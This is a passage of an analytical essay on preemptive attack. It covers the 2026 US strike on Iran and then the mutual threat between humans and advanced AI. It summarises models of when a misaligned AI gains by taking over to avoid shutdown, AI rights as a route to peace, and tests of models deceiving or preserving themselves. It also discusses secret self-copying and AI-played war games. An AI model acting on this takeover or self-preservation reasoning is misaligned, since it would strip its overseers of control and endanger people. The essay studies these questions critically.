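President Trump said that Iran was going to attack first. In his written report to Congress two days after the war began, he said only that the threat had become "untenable" (White House, 2026). The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center then resigned, writing that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation". DAWN (2026), a campaign group, argued that the attack did not meet Webster's condition of "no moment for deliberation", because it followed weeks of military build-up and three rounds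 of talks, which the Omani mediator had called a breakthrough the day before the attack.

The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), submitted under Article 51, argued that any analysis of whether the threat was imminent had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, including the seizure of American hostages, the bombing of a Marine barracks and over a hundred attacks on American forces between 2021 and 2024. It also said that Iran was expanding its missile production to shield its nuclear programme, and that diplomacy had failed because Iran would not negotiate in good faith.

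A long record of violence is evidence of hostility, so it was relevant to the letter's argument. But it shows what kind of enemy Iran was, and it would have been much the same in 2016 or 2036, so it is weak evidence that an attack was imminent. Just Security objects that past attacks do not create a permanent right to strike back. The United States settled the hostage crisis by agreement in 1981 and did not cite it when fighting Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988.

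The letter also gave the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz as a purpose of the war. Crawford's condition about defending lives would exclude this purpose. Iran closed the strait in early March in response to the attack.

### Striking first because an ally will

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, offered another justification. He said the United States expected an attack on Iran (by Israel), knew that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and was "not going to sit there and absorb a blow".

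On the island, this would be like burning the ship because a second settlement was about to attack it and the crew would then shell everyone within range. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) points out that the argument depends on two uncertain predictions. If there were an 80% chance that Israel would attack Iran and an 80% chance that Iran would then respond against American forces, the chance of an attack on those forces would be only 64%.

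According to the article, such a strike might in theory be justified for a true bystander if the expected first attack was lawful and the evidence was solid. The United States was not a bystander, because it had planned the attack with Israel for months. Settlers who had supplied the pitch could protect themselves by withdrawing from the plan. Trump contradicted Rubio's account within hours, and Rubio later retreated from it.

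### A war that had never stopped

In April, the State Department's legal adviser published a fuller defence, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which said that the United States did not rely on imminence. It argued that Israel, the United States and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least June 2025, that the ceasefire that month had only paused it, and that all sides had kept planning for more fighting. It claimed that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show again that its use of force is necessary and proportionate, but said the war would pass both tests.

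In a footnote, the memorandum also defended the wider sense of imminence, arguing that a state threatened by a "self-avowedly hostile actor" should not have to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, because its last effective chance to defend itself may come before the enemy has the weapon. The argument is serious, since a nuclear-armed Iran would have been much harder to stop. It is also stricter than premise 5, because it applies only against a state that has declared its hostility. But it treats A's chance to defend itself as ending when B becomes able to attack, so A would have to predict from B's words and record that B would one day choose to.

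Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) replies that the memorandum confuses the law on how states must fight with the law on when they may. The first applies whenever a conflict exists, even if one side started it illegally. Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. The reply also notes that Trump had announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025, and that the memorandum identified no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after that announcement. Both of Iran's barrages against Israel in 2024 had followed Israeli attacks.

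The theory has another drawback if both sides can use it. If the conflict had never ended, Iran could equally have launched a surprise attack in February 2026 and called it a continuation of the fighting. For states with a long history of violence, the theory would remove the imminence requirement.

The lawyers who defended Israel's operation in 2025 as part of an existing war found that argument harder to make in 2026. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), they noted that ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front, and that the earlier strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which made the danger less urgent.

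### How lawyers and states responded

Most international lawyers who commented thought the attack illegal. More than a hundred experts signed a letter saying it violated the UN Charter, according to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, had been open to a legal defence of the 2025 operation but saw no similar justification for another attack in 2026.

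Governments were more divided. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said this was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation did not comply with international norms but called it justified for global security. Spain, and later Italy, called it illegal. France did too, but blamed Iran for the escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response.

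On 11 March, the Security Council voted thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking seven neighbouring countries. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Khachatryan attributes the omission to the American veto and denies that it implied the strikes were lawful. He thinks Iran was entitled to strike back at Israeli and American forces, but not to send drones against a gas complex in Abu Dhabi or a hotel in Dubai.

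The 2025 defenders saw two ideas behind the milder reactions. One is that an attack can be illegal but legitimate, which is how many governments viewed NATO's intervention in Kosovo. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and many governments no longer thought its objections deserved much weight. This idea keeps the rule and treats the breach as an exception, but governments rarely agree on whose cause is just.

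The other is the right of self-preservation, a nineteenth-century doctrine that placed a state's survival above its legal obligations. The defenders thought it explained Israel's conduct. For decades Iran had called for Israel's destruction, and the Security Council had failed to remove the danger. They still considered reviving the doctrine highly problematic because any state could abuse it. They wanted international institutions to deal with such threats before they became existential. Iran's government, which had just lost its leader in a surprise attack by two stronger enemies, could also have claimed that its survival was at stake.

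## Humans and advanced AI as possible threats to each other

States can appeal to the UN Charter and the Security Council, however badly these work, but an AI system cannot. Current law treats it as property that its owner may copy, alter or delete, and the courts and police would take the owner's side. Some writers fear that an AI able to resist would have reason to attack humans before they switched it off, and that humans would have reason to destroy it before it attacked them. Either side could therefore be the one deciding whether to eliminate a possible threat as a precaution.

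### Why attacking might be the best move for both

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model relations between humans and an artificial general intelligence as a game. By artificial general intelligence they mean a system at least as capable as people that can carry out long plans by itself. They assume that the AI can anticipate what others will do and that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals humans do not want. They also assume that it has moderate power, so humans cannot be sure of controlling it and it cannot be sure of defeating them.

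Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it includes anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
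| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI ignores them, humans get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If it attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore their dominant strategy, meaning that it gives them more whatever the AI does. The same is true for the AI, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 in peace.

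The payoffs reflect a conflict over resources. A company gets more from an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than from one at 40%, so it will want to replace the second with the first. For the AI being replaced, that means failing to achieve its goals. The company would also get most of the benefit of shutting down the AI, while everyone would bear the risk of retaliation. A limited attack would not help either side much. For example, an AI that killed only the executive who was about to switch it off would then have to contend with everyone else.

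In the model, the two sides want incompatible things and know each other's payoffs. Its reasoning therefore starts from a known conflict and has little bearing on cases where one side merely cannot rule out a threat.

Suppose humans are unsure whether the AI is misaligned and will attack them, or aligned and will work for them. If they leave an aligned AI alone, they will get the whole 6,000 that peace produces. Given the other figures in the table, they should attack only if they think the AI is more than 50% likely to be misaligned. Salib and Goldstein do argue that misalignment is likely, because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the intended goals. But that argument relies on evidence, which premise 5 was supposed to make unnecessary.

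The payoffs are also open to dispute. Salib and Goldstein intend them to allow for the risk of defeat, so 5,000 must be the value of a surprise attack after counting that risk. If success were worth 5,000 and failure nothing, attacking a peaceful opponent would be better than peace only if it succeeded more than 60% of the time. At lower odds, each side would prefer peace if it could trust the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that one could model the situation this way, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to prepare for a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't make one more likely.

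A draft forum post, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, changes the payoffs to represent an economy in which humans and AI already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, humans get 3,500 from peace and only 3,000 from attacking a peaceful AI, so they no longer want to strike first. The AI still gets 4,000 by attacking and 3,500 from peace, so it attacks, and humans who expect this also attack.

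If the AI depends deeply on humans, it needs them to maintain its data centres and extract its raw materials. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,000 to the AI and 2,000 to humans. Each side does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. The AI would attack only if it thought the chance of a human attack was above about 67%, and humans would attack only if they thought the chance of an AI attack was above 80%. These figures are invented, like the original ones, but the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the figures chosen.

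According to the post, an AI is also unlikely ever to face a united humanity. It would face particular companies and governments, and one of them might attack it even if most people would rather not take the risk.

### What a right to trade would change

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. They also consider giving it a right not to be deleted or have its goals changed, while still letting humans make it work on human projects. Suppose that under this right an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than attack, which would get it 1,000, and humans would rather exploit the AI than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000.

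But this works only for some payoffs. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, but an AI left alone would attack. The AI might not believe the promise anyway, since humans would lose whatever it gained from the right. If it were growing stronger, humans would also have the usual reason to strike a rising power early.

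Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But an AI could make a small bargain, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got by attacking.

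This leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would simply mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is not always true. If each exchange is worth 99% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each exchange must be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. This is less demanding than it sounds, since a party that traded every day would meet it by valuing next year's trade at a little over 80% of this year's, though an AI that discounted the future more steeply would not.

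The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned. A real attacker would keep its earnings and add the spoils to them, so past trade does not deter an attack. Peace lasts only while future trade is worth more than attacking.

Humans would then need to have something to sell for as long as the AI could attack them. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, even if AI became better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI short of computing power might similarly pay people to look after its servers. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of something people need to live, such as energy, would do better to seize the power supply and let them die.

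Rights could also make an AI more dangerous, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself or keep its activities private. They add that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. This argument depends on the original payoffs. If the AI would otherwise have been peaceful, making it rich could create a new danger. Delay may also do harm, because humans might have defeated the AI when it was weaker.

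Mutual attack remains possible even if the remedy works. Each side prefers trade only if it expects the other to trade, so contracts would turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like a Hobbesian trap. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a party should keep trading unless it thinks the other is more than 83% likely to attack. If trade is worth 5,100, that threshold falls to about 9%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AI is still too weak to demand them, because a concession humans did not have to make would be a more convincing sign of their intentions.

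### An AI that can be switched off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI that cares only about its own task would gain by taking control from humans. The AI earns a reward r at every step while it is running. At each step, humans have a probability p of shutting it down for good. The AI values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it stays under human control, its expected total is

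r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over at once, it pays a cost C and misses the first reward, but nobody can ever shut it down. Its total is then

γr/(1 − γ) − C

With r at 1, γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, staying under control is worth about 50 to the AI and a takeover is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore does better by taking over if C is less than about 49.

The AI faces a 1% chance of being shut down at every step. Over a hundred steps, the chance of a shutdown is about 63%, and over enough steps a shutdown is almost certain. This AI therefore knows far more about what humans will do to it than the settlers know about the crew.

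The AI's better choice depends on the figures. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.1% a step, staying under control is worth about 91, and taking over is better only if the penalty for it is less than about 8. If humans never shut the AI down, staying is worth 100, and taking over is worse even with no penalty. The same is true for an AI that cares much less about the future. With γ at 0.9 and a 1% chance of a shutdown a step, it gets about 9.2 by staying and 9 by taking over without a penalty. A far-sighted system therefore has more reason to resist when humans more readily shut down systems they merely suspect.

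Saklakov assumes, to keep the analysis simple, that a takeover always succeeds. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If a failed takeover is worth nothing because humans switch the AI off immediately, a takeover that succeeds with probability s is worth 99s − C, where C is the value the AI gives up by attempting it. When C is 0, a takeover beats staying under control only if it fails less than about 49% of the time. That limit falls to about 29% when C is 20, and to about 8% when C is 0 and the chance of shutdown is the lower 0.1%. As on the island, a small chance of attack cannot justify a strike that is likely to fail. The limits would be higher if a failed attempt could go unnoticed and the AI could try again.

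The cost C can also include any concern the AI has for people. Saklakov models an aligned AI as having an enormous C, but with the original figures, C only has to exceed 49. An AI would therefore leave humans alone if it minded destroying humanity about as much as losing fifty steps of its own work. However, nobody can yet check reliably that an AI has even this much concern, and Saklakov cites computer science results suggesting that such checks may be extremely hard in general.

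Saklakov also argues that if the AI loses nothing by taking over, peace cannot last, because humans will see the danger and shut the AI down first. This argument requires both sides to know each other's incentives. Humans who knew that the AI had every reason to attack them would be acting on more than a mere possibility.

Saklakov argues that most systems would have such incentives, relying on a proof by Turner and colleagues that, for most possible goals in a broad class of environments, the best strategy involves avoiding shutdown. The proof gives humans some reason to assign AI a higher initial probability of hostility than they would a passing ship. But developers do not pick an AI's goals at random, and a trained system may not follow the best strategy for the goals it has.

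### Language models in simulated crises

In two studies, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) played national leaders making decisions about war, so neither study shows what an AI would do to protect itself.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini five scenarios, each with a plan for military intervention. Seven other facts, such as the probability of a quick victory, each had two possible values, which made 128 versions of each scenario, or 640 in all. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times, and each time the model gave a number from 0 (definitely not invading) to 100 (definitely invading).

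One scenario closely resembles Iraq in 2003. Intelligence services warn that Country B "may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction", but nothing suggests that it plans to attack. Chupilkin calls this preemptive war, although it is prevention by the definitions used on the island. The average score was 32.7, and 18% of the answers were above 50. In another scenario, a great power has massed its forces for an imminent invasion of an ally. The average there was 43.4, with 32% of the answers above 50.

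The model may have been responding to the evidence of an attack, but the scenarios differ in too many other ways to tell. For example, the ally had asked for help, and the threat was to the ally instead of the model's own country. The closing question, which was the same in every scenario, asked whether to invade Country B, and in this scenario Country B was the ally. Evidence of hostility was not among the seven facts that Chupilkin varied, so the study cannot measure its effect.

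Strong domestic support raised the score the most, by about 26 points, followed by a high probability of victory, which raised it by about 23. Expected deaths, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points. A closing window had a clear effect of its own in only two scenarios, one of which was the preventive war. The model's score therefore depended mainly on whether a war would be popular and successful, and neither has any bearing on whether B is dangerous.

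In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more advanced models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from thirty options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and were free to lie. Occasionally an accident made a player's move more aggressive than the one it had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

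No model ever gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. It seemed passive when it had plenty of time, but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose as time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with deadlines, winning every game without one but only a third of those with one. This suggests that a deadline can change how a model plays, but the samples are very small. The percentages imply that GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline and eight with one.

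Payne's seven scenarios included tests of an alliance, contests over resources, threats to a regime's survival and fears of a first strike. In all of them, the players were known rivals in a crisis and could watch each other's actions, so they had evidence about each other from early in the game. The results therefore do not show how a model would treat a stranger who had done nothing.

Both studies have other limitations. The models had nothing to lose, and a model told to play a national leader may be imitating the leaders in the histories and thrillers it learned from. Results also vary greatly between models. When Chupilkin repeated the experiment, GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39.1. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were much more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but their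 behavior also depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

Salib and Goldstein cite tests that bear more closely on shutdown, in which models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves when this served a goal they had been given. These situations were artificial too, but the results are a reason to take the danger seriously. They are evidence about models in general, so they should affect humans' initial estimate of the danger from a new system. To learn more about that system, humans would have to study it.

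### Pausing, restricting and deleting

Suppose a company has built an AI system that could do enormous harm. The system has behaved well and passed every test, but a hostile system might have faked this, so the company cannot rule out an attack.

The company could pause the system, storing it unchanged so that it can run again later. It could restrict the system by letting it run without access to the internet, money or dangerous equipment. Or it could delete every copy. Only deletion is clearly elimination, although a pause that never ended would have much the same effect. Retraining is harder to classify, because the system would still exist but might no longer have the goals it had before.

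A pause removes most of the pressure to decide at once. On the island, the settlers might lose their chance to act with the next tide, but the company can delete a stored system next month as easily as today. Meanwhile, it can test copies of the system in situations that would be too dangerous outside a laboratory. Premises 3 and 4, that A cannot learn B's intentions in time and may lose its chance to act, are then usually false.

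A pause can also be worthwhile at a much lower probability of catastrophe than deletion. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of 100, deletion is a loss of 5, and a month's pause is a loss of 0.05 in work not done. If the system cannot resist, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a catastrophe that month is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Deletion is worthwhile only when the chance of a catastrophe at any time is above 5%. The company has to learn something during the pause rather than keep renewing it, because after a hundred months the loss would be as large as from deletion.

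Pausing also gives the AI less reason to attack. If pauses of ten steps replace the permanent shutdowns in Saklakov's example, staying under control is worth about 91 to the AI instead of 50, and a takeover leaves the AI better off only if its losses from the attempt are less than about 8. But the AI would have to believe that the pause would end, and a company that had deleted its earlier systems might struggle to convince it.

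Deleting an AI system would wrong it only if it has interests that count morally. If it has none, only the people who wanted to use it lose anything. The case for elimination is strongest here, because nobody has to die. But if a possible threat were enough to justify deletion, it would justify deleting every sufficiently capable system, including those that might cure diseases. Pausing a system would usually give the same protection with less loss.

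If the system does have interests, deleting it without evidence of hostility is more like burning the ship. It did not choose its training, so even a dangerous system might be in the position of McMahan's boy with the dangerous genes, whom society may quarantine but may kill only if nothing else would save his victims. A pause would be gentler than most quarantines if the system experienced nothing while stored. If the system could suffer, running for years under tight restrictions might be worse than a pause.

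Nobody knows which description is right. Salib and Goldstein note that some philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status, while others also require the ability to feel pleasure or pain. Another view is that moral status depends on having goals or desires. Scientists also disagree about how consciousness arises. Salib and Goldstein would avoid the problem by basing AI rights on how systems behave, which may be a sensible way to keep the peace. But they also suggest that overriding those rights in an emergency would matter less morally, because the law would have granted them for human safety. That follows only if the system has no interests. If it has interests, deletion would harm it just as much, whatever the law's reason for protecting it. This uncertainty is another reason to pause a system rather than delete it, since the company could restart one it had misjudged.

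An AI that was considering an attack on humans would face the same moral questions. It would have something to defend only if it had interests of its own, in which case it might have a real complaint against a company that was about to delete it for no good reason. But an attack on humanity would kill billions of people who had no part in that decision, and killing them would not be justified under any account of liability.

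A pause will not work if the system has already copied itself to computers that its owner does not control. Deleting the owner's copy would not eliminate the system, so humans would have to find and delete the others too. But copying itself in secret would be evidence of hostility, because a harmless system would have little reason to do this unless it had learned that its owner deleted systems on suspicion.
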